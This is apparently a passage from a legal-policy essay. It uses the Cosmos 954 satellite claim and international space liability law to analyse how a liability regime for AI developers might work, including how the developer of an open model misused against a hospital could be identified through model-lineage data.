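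By then most of the work was over. The Canadian armed forces and the Atomic Energy Control Board had started the search, called Operation Morning Light, on the day of the crash, with American help. Its first phase ended on 20 April and accounted for 86 per cent of the total cost. According to Pietkiewicz, crews flew 608 sorties at an average height of 300 metres, with radiation detectors that kept failing in the Arctic cold. The searchers collected about 65 kilograms of debris. All but two of the fragments were radioactive, some lethally so. The contamination covered 124,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of England. Health Canada's page *COSMOS 954* reports that the teams recovered only about 0.1 per cent of the satellite's power source.

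Absolute liability did not get Moscow to answer quickly, although in theory a State that must pay for a clean-up has an interest in keeping the cost down. Presumably the secrets of a military satellite mattered more to Moscow than a few million dollars. An AI developer might withhold its training methods or its customers' logs for the same reason. The hospital's technicians would need answers within hours, for instance about how the model behaves once inside a network. A liability rule for AI would therefore need a separate duty to answer victims' questions, with a penalty for delay.

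### An undisputed launcher

Canada had little trouble showing that the satellite was Soviet. The Soviet Union had notified the UN Secretary-General of the launch, in a notice published in a UN document dated 22 November 1977. One fragment had Cyrillic lettering. On 14 February 1978 a Soviet delegate, Academician Fedorov, made admissions in a UN subcommittee that confirmed where the debris came from, and the Soviet embassy's note of 31 May confirmed the origin of debris found in the Northwest Territories. The Soviet ambassador had in effect conceded ownership on the first day by explaining where the Soviet Union had expected the satellite to fall.

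If the Soviet Union had denied everything, Canada would still have had the lettering and the American tracking data as evidence. The case was also easy because the Soviet Union had launched its own satellite from its own territory, so no partner, customer or host State shared the liability. It also helped that nobody had altered the satellite after the launch.

The hospital has none of these advantages. The stranger may have deleted the copy of the model used in the attack, and the developer has no reason to volunteer that the model was its own and may not know. The hospital would have to rely on tests of model descent to show whose model it was, where Canada could rely on Soviet admissions that the satellite was theirs.

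### The date and size of the claim

Canada presented its claim on 23 January 1979, according to the diplomatic papers reprinted in International Legal Materials as *Canada* (1979). Two days later, the New Zealand newspaper Press reported in *Canada claims $4M for satellite hunt* (1979) that Canada had filed it. *After the Fall* (Schwartz and Berlin, 1982), a legal analysis of the case, gives the January date in a footnote but 23 March in its text. The March date may come from a second note, of 15 March, in which Canada sent a schedule of its later costs.

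Canada presented its claim one day before the first anniversary of the crash, just inside the treaty's normal one-year limit. If it had waited until March, the Soviet Union could have argued that the claim was too late. Canada could safely send further figures in March because the treaty allows a claimant to revise the amount after the limit has passed.

The table gives the sums in Canadian dollars, as listed in the statement of claim. In the March note, Canada said the second phase had cost less than the amount in the statement, but Schwartz and Berlin, writing after the settlement, still put the claim at the original total.

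| | Cost | Amount claimed | Share claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phase I (24 January to 20 April 1978) | 12,048,239.11 | 4,414,348.86 | 37% |
| Phase II (21 April to 15 October 1978) | 1,921,904.55 | 1,626,825.84 | 85% |
| Total | 13,970,143.66 | 6,041,174.70 | 43% |

The Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million, which was about half of the claim and 21 per cent of the cost. Canada bore the remaining C$11 million or so, including nearly C$8 million that it had not claimed.

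Canada claimed only its incremental costs, leaving out what it would have spent on people and equipment, such as its soldiers and aircraft, even without the crash. The Press gave extra travel, overtime and equipment rental as examples of what the claim covered, and regular salaries as an example of what it excluded. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris*, a 1989 note in the Canadian Yearbook of International Law, attributes the choice to a strict reading of Article XII, the treaty's rule of full restoration.

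Canada's claim was modest in other ways. According to Schwartz and Berlin, Canada left out the roughly $3 million cost of American help because the United States had never made repayment a condition. Canada also asked for no interest on what it had spent, though they thought it could have justified doing so. It reserved the right to interest only from the date of any Claims Commission award.

The incremental rule gives less compensation to victims who prepare by employing their own security staff. Suppose one hospital has a salaried security team and another hires a firm after the attack. If each repair takes $500,000 worth of labour, the second hospital can claim the whole invoice, while the first can claim little more than overtime. Yet the first hospital also lost the ordinary work its team would have done during the repair. A drafter could avoid the problem by letting victims claim a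 reasonable hourly rate for their own staff.

### Is a clean-up damage?

The crash injured nobody and hit no buildings. The treaty's definition of damage does not mention the cost of searching for debris or removing it, so Canada had to argue that its bill fit the definition. It claimed that the debris had made part of its territory unfit for use, and that this was "damage to property". It also argued that general international law obliged it to take reasonable steps to limit the loss, so the Soviet Union should pay for those steps.

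Canada also cited Article VI as a source of this duty to take reasonable care. That reading is strained, because the article only gives the launching State a defence. Canada could have based the duty on the ordinary principle of mitigation alone.

The law professor Peter Haanappel had already objected to this kind of claim in 1978, soon after the crash. He thought the debris had done no measurable damage to the Canadian environment, so Canada had spent the money on preventing damage that might have happened later. He wrote that the treaty's definition of damage could not cover that by any "stretch of the imagination". Schwartz and Berlin answered both parts of the objection.

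They argued that property is damaged when it becomes less suitable for the uses people value it for. Radioactive dust leaves no dent, but it may stop people from living, hunting or farming where it falls. A satellite that flattens a building already due for demolition may do no damage at all. Nobody could put an exact price on the contaminated land, but that did not matter, because Canada had cleaned it up and could measure the loss by its recorded costs.

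Most of the land the teams searched turned out to be harmless, so Schwartz and Berlin also had to explain why the Soviet Union should pay for searching it. In their example, the army of a country called Chelm strays into neighbouring Largovia while practising laying land mines, and cannot say afterwards where it put them. Largovia sweeps the whole area and finds only a few. They thought Chelm should pay for the entire sweep, because nobody could safely use any of the land until Largovia finished it. They would give the same answer if Largovia had found no mines.

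The hospital is in much the same position. The intruder may have tampered with 5 of its 500 computers, but the staff cannot trust the other 495 until somebody has checked them. By Schwartz and Berlin's reasoning, the developer would owe the cost of checking all 500, whereas Haanappel's would cover little beyond the 5. Anyone calculating the cost of responding to a network intrusion, such as the one in July 2026 at Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, must choose between the same two approaches. Schwartz and Berlin have the better argument, provided that the victim had good reason to suspect danger and searched at a reasonable cost.

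Their test of usefulness would also help the hospital, whose scrambled records, like the contaminated land, are physically intact but useless. It would not settle whether data is property. In a 1972 report cited by Schwartz and Berlin, US Senate committee staff interpreted the treaty as excluding non-physical damage, such as the jamming of radio signals. If an AI rule copied the treaty's definition, a court would have to choose between these readings.

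Schwartz and Berlin then took on the harder question of whether a victim can recover money spent before any damage has happened. They compared three owners facing a fire. The first rebuilds after the house burns down, the second puts out the fire before it destroys the house, and the third digs a trench and the fire never reaches the property. They thought it perverse to pay the first two and refuse the third, since the law is meant to encourage people to stop losses early.

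They accepted that claims must have a limit, and that a State could not claim the annual budget of a permanent team kept ready for falling satellites from the launching States. They were less sure about the cost of precautions against a particular object, such as the American space station Skylab, which fell in July 1979, but they would have allowed the claim where the threat was clear and imminent.

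This limit would matter far more for AI models than it did for satellites. Cosmos 954 could come down only once, on one strip of land, while a modified model could attack any hospital with an internet connection. If the attack made the news, hundreds of hospitals might disconnect their drug pumps and hire consultants. Under Schwartz and Berlin's test, a hospital could probably recover these costs if it had found the same attacker probing its network, but probably not if it had acted on general alarm. Without a limit like this, a developer might owe more for other people's precautions than for the attack itself.

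Victims may also spend money for mixed reasons. Schwartz and Berlin thought Moscow might have suspected that the searchers were partly trying to learn how the satellite worked. They found no sign that Canada had claimed a substantial amount for intelligence work and said that any such claim would have been inadmissible. A hospital that replaces an old network with a better one after an attack raises a similar problem, because part of the bill covers an improvement it would have had to buy eventually.

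Psychological harm was another possible argument for Canada. Residents of Baker Lake had asked an officer what the radiation would do to the caribou, the fish and themselves. Several commentators read "impairment of health" in the treaty as including some harm to the mind. Schwartz and Berlin thought this plausible, but they doubted that anyone could put a monetary value on mild anxiety across a whole region. They would have used the anxiety mainly as another reason the clean-up was necessary.

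A treaty can settle in advance whether response costs are recoverable. The 1992 convention on liability for oil pollution expressly covers reasonable measures to restore the environment and to prevent or minimise further damage (Government of Canada, 2018). If the space treaty had contained such a clause, Haanappel would have had little to object to. The parties could still have argued about the amount. After a vessel discharged oil at Wright's Cove, Nova Scotia, in January 2021, the Canadian Coast Guard claimed C$2,543,803.16 for its response under Canadian law. Ship and Rail Compensation Canada, which runs a fund for such claims, offered C$1,339,930.08, or 53 per cent. Canada recovered a similar share of its claim from Moscow, although two cases are too few to show a pattern. A clause on response costs would be easy to add to an AI rule and would spare the hospital from having to argue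 that such costs are recoverable, but the developer's insurer would still scrutinise the amount.

### Arguments from outside the treaty

Besides its claim under the treaty, Canada argued that the satellite had violated its sovereignty simply by entering its territory. Schwartz and Berlin called this argument "extremely weak". The closest precedent was the Trail Smelter case, in which fumes from a smelter in British Columbia had damaged crops in Washington State. The tribunal made Canada pay for the damage, but it based Canada's duty on serious and clearly proved harm. In the Lake Lanoux arbitration, another tribunal held that France could alter the flow of a river into Spain as long as it did not seriously harm Spanish interests.

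Canada had once won $25,000 from the United States despite losing no money, after an American revenue ship sank the I'm Alone, a Canadian-registered vessel smuggling liquor. But the Americans sank the I'm Alone on purpose, while nobody intended the satellite to land in Canada, so Moscow had not challenged Canada's authority over its territory. The trespass argument also failed under the Convention, because its definition of damage does not include an affront to a State's dignity. During the drafting, the Soviet delegate had expressly opposed nominal damages, token payments for a wrong that causes no loss.

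A government might likewise want to claim compensation when it finds a foreign developer's model in its networks, even if the model has done no harm. Under Schwartz and Berlin's reasoning, the developer's State would owe nothing, although a State that had deliberately sent an agent to break in could not plausibly call the intrusion an accident.

Canada's most ambitious argument was that absolute liability had become a general principle of international law. Canada cited the many States that had joined the Convention and other treaties that apply the principle to high-risk activities. If this were right, a State harmed by a dangerous AI model could claim compensation from the developer's State without an AI treaty.

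Schwartz and Berlin thought there was a strong case for strict liability for damage by satellites, even towards countries outside the space treaties. But they doubted that Canada could use it against the Soviet Union. Both countries had accepted a detailed treaty on this subject, and Canada was using the treaty's procedure, so it could hardly take the treaty's benefits while avoiding its limits.

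Extending the principle from satellites to all dangerous activities would be harder still. States usually accept liability without fault for one activity at a time, after negotiating defences and limits, which suggests they do not think a general rule already binds them. Pedrazzi describes the space treaty's rule as close to unique in international law, which also counts against Canada's argument. No tribunal ever ruled on that argument, so a lawyer for the victims of an AI model could cite Canada's opinion but not a decision.

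In its reply to the claim, the Soviet Union called the crash an "unintentional emergency landing", perhaps to invoke the old rule that a ship in distress may take shelter in a foreign port. Schwartz and Berlin thought this would not have helped, because the rule exists to save people and valuable property, and nobody wanted the debris, which the Soviets had hoped would burn up. Even a ship entitled to shelter may be liable for damage it causes on the way in.

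### The settlement

Negotiators met in February, June and November 1980. The treaty gives the parties a year to negotiate, and the first session came soon after that year ended, when Canada could have demanded a Claims Commission. That possibility may have helped persuade Moscow to negotiate, but the threat was limited because Moscow could have declined to follow the commission's award.

The two governments settled the claim without convening a commission, signing a protocol in Moscow on 2 April 1981. Its three short articles provide that the Soviet Union would pay C$3 million "in full and final settlement of all matters connected with the disintegration" of the satellite, that Canada would accept the payment, and that the protocol would take effect on signature (Government of Canada, 1981). The protocol does not mention the Liability Convention, and the Soviet Union did not admit liability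 in it.

Pietkiewicz goes too far in concluding from this that the Convention's provisions "are dead" because the two States settled the matter by diplomacy and named no legal basis for the payment. The treaty directs States to negotiate before they turn to a commission, so a negotiated payment is one of the outcomes its drafters had in mind. Canada also based its claim on the treaty's articles and met the treaty's time limit. But Pietkiewicz is right that we can learn little from the payment about what those articles mean. The Soviet Union may have paid because it thought it was liable, or because C$3 million was a cheap way to end an embarrassment.

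Other critics have treated the payment of half the claim as proof that the treaty compensates victims badly. *Liability for Damage Caused by Space Debris* calls this an oversimplification, because the negotiators also considered earlier lump-sum settlements, politics, and whether it was worth prolonging the talks. The fraction also overstates how much of its costs Canada recovered, because Canada had already left more than half of them out of the claim. Nor does the fraction show how much Moscow thought it owed, since a lump sum does not show which costs the payer accepted.

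In its note of 31 May 1978, the Soviet Union said that its specialists considered the radiation generally safe for the Canadian population, and that in their own country they would have stopped searching. If that was Moscow's real position, the argument was mainly about whether Canada had searched too much. An AI developer could accept absolute liability and still object that a hospital's bill was too high, using experts to say that a competent team would have restored the network in half the time.

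Canada also gave up its right to claim more if further damage came to light. It had reserved that right in its statement of claim, and most of the reactor core was still missing, but it settled "all matters" in return for a guaranteed payment. The risk was tolerable because the satellite could not fall again. After a model release, however, copies remain in circulation, and someone could use the same weights to attack the same hospital a month after it had settled. The hospital's lawyers would need to limit any settlement to the one attack, and the developer could never be sure it had finished paying.

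## State practice since 1981: private launches, satellites sold in orbit and claims not made

The Soviet payment of 1981 did not settle what the Convention requires, and governments later disagreed about why it was made. A working group of the UN's space committee (COPUOS) discussed the payment in 2002. The *Draft report of the Chairman of the Working Group* (UN COPUOS, 2002) records one view that the money was paid because of liability under the Convention and another that it was a gesture of goodwill. No State has made a claim since 1981.

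Companies took over much of the launching, and some began to buy and sell satellites already in orbit. Governments had to fit these deals into a definition of "launching State" that diplomats had drafted with government rockets in mind. Like a developer that has published a model's weights, a State whose company has sold a satellite may have to pay for damage caused by something it no longer controls.

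### What it means to procure a launch

Of the four ways to become a launching State, procuring a launch has caused the most trouble. Wedenig and Nelson (2024), in *Ready for Launch (or Not)?*, report that the negotiators knew the word "procures" was open to several readings but kept it to match the Outer Space Treaty. Wedenig and Nelson imagine a satellite owned by a Dutch company, built by a French company, financed by a Japanese bank and insured by a German firm. It relies on Indian flight control technology and is launched from the United States on a rocket designed in New Zealand. The United States is plainly a launching State, because the launch used its territory. Perhaps only the Dutch company procured the launch, or perhaps all the others did too, in which case their home States could also be liable.

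The official translations do not agree either. Schrogl and Davies (2002) explain in *A new look at the "launching State"* that the English word suggests a State that paid for the launch or benefited from it, while the Russian word means that the State organised the launch. The Japanese bank paid but organised nothing, so Japan might be liable under the English text but not under the Russian one.

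A broad reading gives victims more States to claim from, but Schrogl and Davies, who were the chairman and secretary of the UN working group, saw drawbacks. Every State that might be liable would want to check the launch and require insurance, so the launch company could have to satisfy several governments for one launch. A State that had only helped to pay for the launch might know little about the rocket, because export rules can keep the technical data from it, and it might then demand far more insurance than the risk justified.

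A rule that made everyone who "procures" a model release liable would have the same problem. A frontier model may depend on an investor's money, a cloud company's computers and a large customer's order. The hospital would gain some wealthy defendants, but the investor would have to insure a training run it could not inspect. A statute that listed the roles that carry liability would be better than one that left courts to interpret "procures".

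Companies can also choose where to launch. Sea Launch, a venture of American, Russian, Ukrainian and Norwegian companies, made its first launch in 1999 from a converted oil platform on the high seas, outside any State's territory. It was initially headquartered in the Cayman Islands. Lawyers worried that a victim might be unable to identify any launching State, or that such companies would choose a State with lax safety rules. According to Schrogl and Davies, American law dealt with much of the problem in practice. It requires American citizens and companies, and many foreign companies under American control, to get a licence even for launches abroad. Sea Launch needed one because Boeing owned a share of it.

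An AI developer could move its release more easily than Sea Launch moved its rockets, by publishing the weights from a server in a country with no liability rule. The American answer would work here too, because a rule based on who owns and controls the developer is much harder to avoid than one based on where the server is.

### The UN review and Resolution 59/115

In 1998 Germany and 19 other European States proposed several improvements to the registration treaty, including a study of whether the definition of a launching State still covered every kind of launch. Russia objected to discussing one space treaty apart from the others. The United States would not accept anything that might lead to an official interpretation or an amendment. After talks in Bonn that December, the governments agreed that a working group would review the definition from 2000 to 2002.

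The working group stressed that its conclusions were not an authoritative interpretation of the Convention. It recommended that States pass laws to license and supervise their nationals' space activities, that partners in a launch agree on who would pay for damage at each stage of a mission, and that States consider harmonising their voluntary practices. It discussed but did not decide whether the definition could take account of changes of ownership in orbit. One delegation warned that harmonised practices must not reduce victims' rights.

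Some delegations wanted the General Assembly to adopt the recommendations as a resolution. They could not get consensus in 2002, but the Assembly passed Resolution 59/115 on 10 December 2004. The resolution reflects the working group's conclusions and was the Assembly's first devoted to space law since 1996, according to Schrogl (2005), in *The UN General Assembly Resolution "Application of the concept of the 'launching State'"*.

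Governments left the definition of a launching State alone and managed its consequences through licences and contracts. No accident had forced them to do more. This is a warning against leaving a vague definition in an AI treaty to be fixed later, because States that benefit from the vagueness can block a change once they have joined.

### How liability stays with the seller

A company that buys a working satellite doesn't have to wait for construction or risk a failed launch. Dasgupta (2016), in *On-Orbit Transfer of Satellites between States*, adds that banks and insurers prefer such deals because the satellite already works and may already have customers.

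The British satellite BSB-1A was launched from the United States in 1989. Britain procured the launch and the United States supplied the territory, so both became launching States. In 1996 a Swedish company bought the satellite in orbit and renamed it Sirius 1. In Dasgupta's analysis, Sweden then had the duty under the Outer Space Treaty to authorise and supervise the satellite's activities. Britain and the United States remained liable for any damage it caused, because liability depends on who took part in the launch.

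If a satellite sold in this way fell from a low orbit onto a Norwegian town, Norway could demand the whole cost of the damage from Britain, even if no British company had controlled the satellite for ten years. Britain could ask the United States, the other launching State, to contribute. It could recover money from the Swedish buyer only if a contract or national law allowed it.

It is less clear whether Sweden became liable too. Sweden put the satellite on its own register and notified the UN in 1999. Only a launching State can register a space object under the registration treaty, so Schrogl and Davies thought Sweden seemed to regard itself as one, although they knew of no Swedish part in the launch. But the working group left open whether a State accepts liability by registration alone.

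Other buyers' States have denied that they are liable. Inmarsat, an international satellite organisation, became a private company, and its satellites passed to British ownership. In 2002 Britain told the UN that it was not a launching State for them because it had taken no part in the launches. The Netherlands said the same about four satellites that a Dutch company had taken over from Intelsat, another international organisation. France and the United States had been the launching States for those four, and in Dasgupta's view both States are still liable.

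A transfer between two launching States is simpler because both are already liable. When Britain handed Hong Kong to China in 1997, the registration of four satellites passed to China. Britain was liable because a Hong Kong company had procured the launches, and China was liable because the satellites had been launched from its territory. A victim could therefore claim from either country both before and after the handover.

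Schrogl and Davies suggested one could argue that the buyer's State is liable because it has obtained some benefit from the launch, even though it was not involved at the time. This would put liability on the State with the power to prevent the damage. But a company that buys a satellite seven years after the launch has not procured the launch in any ordinary sense. The argument also conflicts with Foster's reading, under which a State does not become liable merely by benefiting.

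This result is strange, but it helps victims. If liability passed to the buyer's State, the owner of a failing satellite could sell it cheaply to a company in a country outside the Convention, and a victim might have nobody to claim against. An AI developer could likewise sell a dangerous model to a company with no assets. Victims would be safest if the seller stayed liable and the buyer became liable too. Sweden may have accepted something like this for Sirius 1, but Britain and the Netherlands refused it.

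### Licences, insurance and the right to be repaid

Under the Convention, a State must compensate foreign governments for accidents caused by its companies, which owe those governments nothing themselves. States have therefore passed laws to control the risk and recover the money from the companies. Von der Dunk, in *Technology and the Unique Challenges of Applying Law* (2025), sees these laws as a predictable response to the treaty, since a State that may have to pay has a strong incentive to make the operator reimburse it.

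A typical national space law requires the operator to buy insurance and get a licence, which lets the government check the mission's safety. If the State has to compensate another State, it can recover the money from the operator. *To Boldly Go Where No Law Has Gone Before* (Perry, 2025) lists Austria, Belgium, Denmark, the Netherlands, South Korea, Sweden, Britain and the United Arab Emirates among the countries with this right. Many laws limit what the operator owes to the amount of its compulsory insurance, so the taxpayer pays the rest.

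Estonia is considering a harsher rule. Its cabinet backed a bill on 26 November 2026 that would normally require €60 million of insurance per incident, according to Teige (2026), in *Satellite Damage Beyond Insurance*. The bill would let the State recover everything it had paid from the operator, even if the operator was not at fault. If Estonia paid another country €100 million, the operator would owe the €40 million beyond its insurance, which Estonia would bear itself under a law that capped recovery at the insured sum.

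In the United States, a licensed launch company must insure against the "maximum probable loss", an estimate of the largest loss reasonably likely to happen. If claims exceed the required insurance, the government pays the excess up to a further limit. Estonia's bill would make the company responsible for an extreme loss, while the American scheme makes the public pay part of it. Governments that want to attract launch companies may prefer the American approach, and governments that want to attract AI developers would have the same incentive.

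Some countries also let victims claim directly from the company. According to Perry, British and Danish law make private operators strictly liable for injury and property damage on the ground. Britain reduces the payment if the victim was careless, whereas Denmark does so only if the victim was grossly negligent or acted intentionally. The British version is closer to the American proposal of 1962, which would suit the hospital case better.

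States have also dealt with transfers. Austria and Denmark require an operator to get permission before transferring a space object, and Denmark can make permission conditional on the new owner's promise to indemnify the State. Schrogl and Davies report that when China launches satellites for others, it makes agreements that end its share of the liability once the satellite is in the right orbit. After that, the State that controls the satellite is supposed to pay. These agreements only divide the cost among the launching States, so a victim can still collect the full amount from China.

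Satellite repair and debris removal have made such agreements more complicated, because one country's spacecraft may take hold of another's. Britain and New Zealand signed a non-binding arrangement for these missions in Milan in October 2024, and the UK Space Agency published a summary on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *UK Publishes Summary of UK-New Zealand Satellite-Servicing Liability Framework* (2026), the arrangement divides a mission into five stages: launch, intermediary operations, transfer of the servicing spacecraft, servicing, and disposal of the client's satellite. During servicing, the States behind the two spacecraft may split liability equally. They can also involve a State that gains an interest after responsibility for operations is transferred. A separate agreement for each mission sets the details, and the summary doesn't identify any mission that has one. An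 earlier presentation to the UN, in the UK government's *Annex C* (2024), also describes joint handling of claims from third parties.

If an AI treaty made a developer's home State liable, that State would have similar reasons to license releases, require insurance and make the sale of a model subject to its approval. But it might not be able to judge the risk. Von der Dunk doubts that governments still have the expertise to decide which private space companies are safe, now that those companies, especially in the United States, can hire most of the best people. AI regulators have the same difficulty. A government could leave more of the cost with the developer, who understands the model better, but that protects the State only if the developer can pay.

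### When a stranger takes control

A launching State stays liable even if criminals break into its satellite's control system and bring the satellite down on a foreign town, because the Convention's only defence concerns conduct on the claimant's side. Perry agrees that the launching State is liable when someone else takes control of the object or interferes with how it works.

The result is odder still if the hijackers steer State A's satellite into State B's and the wreckage kills people in State C. State C can collect full compensation from either A or B, and A would bear more of the final cost if it had left the satellite's command link badly protected. The hijackers owe nothing under the Convention, and neither does their own government unless it was a launching State for one of the satellites. That government might be responsible under general international law if it had ordered the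 attack, but a claimant would have to prove that it did.

Perry criticises the rule as unfair when the person responsible escapes liability, and argues that the threat of having to pay then no longer deters anyone. A blameless State pays instead, and may become too cautious about launching. A hostile government could also exploit the rule by hijacking a rival's satellite and using it to injure another country, leaving the rival liable.

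Article XII says that compensation must follow international law and the principles of justice and equity. Perry mentions an argument that it would therefore be unjust to charge a State for damage that its own conduct did not cause. The argument is weak because Article XII concerns the amount of compensation, and absolute liability already makes States pay without having done anything wrong. If a commission accepted the argument, the victims of a hijacking would also have nobody to pay them.

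There are better answers to the criticism. Perry accepts that the rule is tolerable as a way of compensating victims, since governments can pay when nobody else can. No liability rule would deter a hijacker whom nobody can identify. But the launching State, unlike the people on the ground, can make its operators protect their control systems before it licenses them, so the rule may still discourage careless security.

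This last answer works only while the liable State has some influence over the satellite. After a sale abroad, the original launching State can no longer order the operator to change its passwords. A developer that has published a model's weights likewise has no influence over the copies. Liability could still affect what the developer does before release, such as how thoroughly it tests whether someone could cheaply remove the model's refusals.

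Part of the unfairness would disappear if the party that paid the victim could recover the money from the attacker. The Convention lets a launching State recover only from the other launching States. An AI rule could let the developer recover from anyone who misused the model. That right would be valuable if the attacker were a company or a government, but worthless against the untraceable stranger in the hospital case.

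### Falling debris and the missing claims

About a tonne of debris still falls to Earth every week, according to The Irish Times' *Watch the skies* (2026). *The risk of space debris falling to Earth and causing deaths* (David, 2026) reports that the chance of it hurting someone is low compared with everyday risks but has grown with the number of launches. However, the Convention often does not cover the incidents that reach the news.

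In 2024 a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet from the International Space Station went through the roof and two floors of a family's house in Florida. Brown (2026, *In 2024, a piece of a 5,800-pound battery pallet*) uses the case to point out that the space treaties give victims no direct international claim against private companies. The family could not use the Convention against the United States either, because it does not cover damage to a launching State's own nationals. By June 2024 they had sought compensation from NASA.

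Their claim was harder to make under American law than a foreign family's would have been under the Convention. Perry explains that the Federal Tort Claims Act, which allows people to sue the federal government, requires proof of negligence or other wrongful conduct. The Act also excludes claims over discretionary decisions by officials, and NASA could argue that discarding the pallet in that way was such a decision. A separate law allows NASA to settle claims even when it is not legally liable, but normally only up to $25,000. NASA must refer larger claims to Congress if it thinks they have merit.

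If the fragment had hit a house in the Bahamas instead, the Bahamian owner's government could have claimed compensation without proving fault and with no cap on the amount, provided the Bahamas had joined the Convention. Under an AI rule copied from the treaty, a hospital in the developer's own country would be in the same position as the Florida family.

In December 2023 Newsweek reported on a video of falling Chinese rocket debris exploding in a village in China. Perry cites this as a real-world example of damage from the sky. Chinese villagers could not use the Convention against China, so any compensation would depend on Chinese law and the authorities' willingness to pay.

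Both incidents help explain why the Convention has rarely been used. Launching countries cover a lot of land, and when debris falls on their own people there is no international claim. A foreign government also has to decide that the damage is worth a diplomatic dispute, and damage as small as a broken roof seldom is. Foreign victims can sue in the launching State's courts instead, and small losses may be settled privately. The lack of claims is therefore weak evidence either that absolute liability has made launches safer or that it has failed.

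Claims over AI models would probably be more frequent and more varied. An attack over a network can reach many foreign organisations at once, and some would lose only a few thousand dollars. Few foreign ministries would pursue claims of that size one by one. A rule that relied on governments to claim for their citizens might leave most of these victims unpaid, even when everyone agreed whose model caused the damage.

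### Liability after control is lost

States have accepted permanent liability for satellites they no longer control, and companies have continued to launch and sell them. This suggests that such a rule would not necessarily destroy an industry. But no State has yet had to pay for damage caused by a satellite that its company had sold, and a possible future cost is much easier to accept than an actual payment.

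States have also managed the risk mainly by acting before they lose control of the satellite. Each sale involves one satellite and one known buyer, and the seller's government may be able to refuse permission or demand an indemnity. The buyer has paid for a valuable asset and usually has a business to protect. If the seller's State later pays for an accident, it knows whom to pursue.

An AI developer could follow a similar procedure if it sold a hosted model to another company. The regulator could check the buyer's security and insurance, and the buyer could agree to repay the developer for any damage after the sale. The developer would remain liable to victims but would have a realistic chance of recovering what it paid them.

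Publishing a model's weights differs from selling a satellite in orbit because the developer gives up control to everyone at once. It cannot approve each person who downloads the model or count on an indemnity from them. A satellite has one operator at a time, while thousands of people may be independently running and altering copies of a model. The developer's only real chance to control the risk is before publication, so permanent liability would mainly add to the expected cost of publishing. A legislator may want that for a model that could help a stranger to kill people. But the developer of a useful model with little dangerous capability might withhold it because it could not estimate the cost of every later misuse.

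The developer's exposure could also last longer. A satellite in low orbit eventually burns up or falls, ending its launching State's risk, while copies of a model do not wear out. As a compromise, a legislator could end or reduce the developer's liability after a fixed number of years, on the grounds that an old model adds little to what an attacker could do with newer ones. But a hospital attacked with the old model after that date would still have to compensate patients and restore systems, so the legislator would have to find another payer, such as a public fund.

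## Measurements of model descent: can the original developer be identified?

However long a developer's liability lasts, a victim can rely on it only after showing whose model did the damage. Canada had only one government to deal with, but several parties may have contributed to the model that harmed the hospital. Investigators must identify the base model the stranger started from. They may also need to know who made each change, since the stranger may have downloaded a version someone else had already altered. Even if a court knew the model's whole history, it would still have to decide whose contribution caused the damage.

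Researchers can now identify the base model fairly reliably if they have a copy of the altered one. They have much less evidence for identifying the people who altered it, and no test of descent can determine how much of the harm each party caused.

### What the public repositories show

Most of the evidence about descent comes from Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *Hugging Face报告* (2026) that the site held more than 3 million models by the end of November 2026. Someone who uploads a model can name the model it came from, and researchers use these entries to draw family trees of models.

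Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, traced descent among 1.86 million models. A model from IBM's Granite series, at the root of one of their smaller trees, had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. A few chains ran to nearly 40 generations, but most were short. Of 191,072 links between a fine-tuned model and its parent, 40,922 (21 per cent) continued to a recorded grandparent and 10,965 (6 per cent) to a great-grandparent. A typical court case would therefore involve one or two recorded modifiers, plus any who left no record.

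Many models have no recorded parent. Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*, searched several fields of each model's entry and found a usable link to a parent for 750,495 of 2,556,240 models, or 29 per cent. Some of the others must be original models with no parent to declare, so hidden derivatives make up less than 71 per cent of the total, but the entries don't show how much less.

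A model's written description, called its model card, can sometimes identify the base model even when the card's structured entries are missing. *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* (2026) removed those entries from the cards of 2,055 derivatives with known base models. A simple program then listed the model names in the remaining text in order of appearance, and the first name was the right base model in 54 per cent of cases. This method is useful given how little effort it takes, but it depends on the modifier having told the truth, which an attacker has no reason to do.

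Model records also get shorter down the chain. Laufer and colleagues found that a parent's card was on average about twice as long as its child's, and that about 30 per cent of derivatives had cards containing a phrase such as "automatically generated". The licence changed between parent and child in 14.98 per cent of the 320,065 links where they could compare it. If each link independently had that chance of a change, the original licence would survive five links only 44 per cent of the time. Most changes were from restrictive licences to permissive ones. For example, Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on a derivative to pass on its terms as well, yet many derivatives carry licences without those terms. A developer that relied on an indemnity clause in its licence would probably find it missing from the licences of many derivatives.

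### Whose base models dominate

A few companies supply most of the base models. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) followed about 1,500 leading open language models and counted the new derivatives that named one of them as a parent. Chinese base models accounted for 10 per cent of new derivatives in November 2023 and 70 per cent in February 2026. Over roughly the same period, the European share fell from a peak of 58 per cent to 4 per cent. Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, accounted for 69 per cent by February 2026 and Meta's Llama for 11 per cent.

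This is nearly as concentrated as space was in the treaty's early years, when two governments accounted for almost everything in orbit. If an AI treaty made the original developer's home State liable, China would be the launching State for most new derivatives, including many made by Americans. From January to July 2026, most American open models with more than 100 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights) were altered or converted versions of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. China would therefore have a strong reason to stay out of such a treaty, or to insist that the modifier's State pay first.

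Counts of derivatives vary widely by source. In August 2026 Alibaba told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives. Hugging Face counted 151,448 in a report that month, quoted by Constellation Research, and ranked Google second with 82,506. Alibaba may have included models on other sites or used a looser definition. If developers had to pay for damage done by derivatives, a company that now advertises the higher count would have good reason to favor the lower one.

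Identifying the modifiers is harder. Hugging Face (2026) reported that individual users and scattered online groups with no clear home country made the models behind about half of all downloads on the site. Many of them only repackage other people's models, often by quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely so that the model runs on a cheaper computer. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) counted downloads of models created between August 2024 and August 2025. The online group lmstudio-community had the largest share, 16.4 per cent, ahead of the Chinese developer DeepSeek with 9.6 per cent.

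A repackager may be the reason a stranger with one ordinary computer could run the model, even though it doesn't train the model further. In the treaty's terms, it looks more like a State that lends its launch site than one that builds the rocket. Under joint and several liability, it could have to pay all the damages, even though it may be only a few volunteers.

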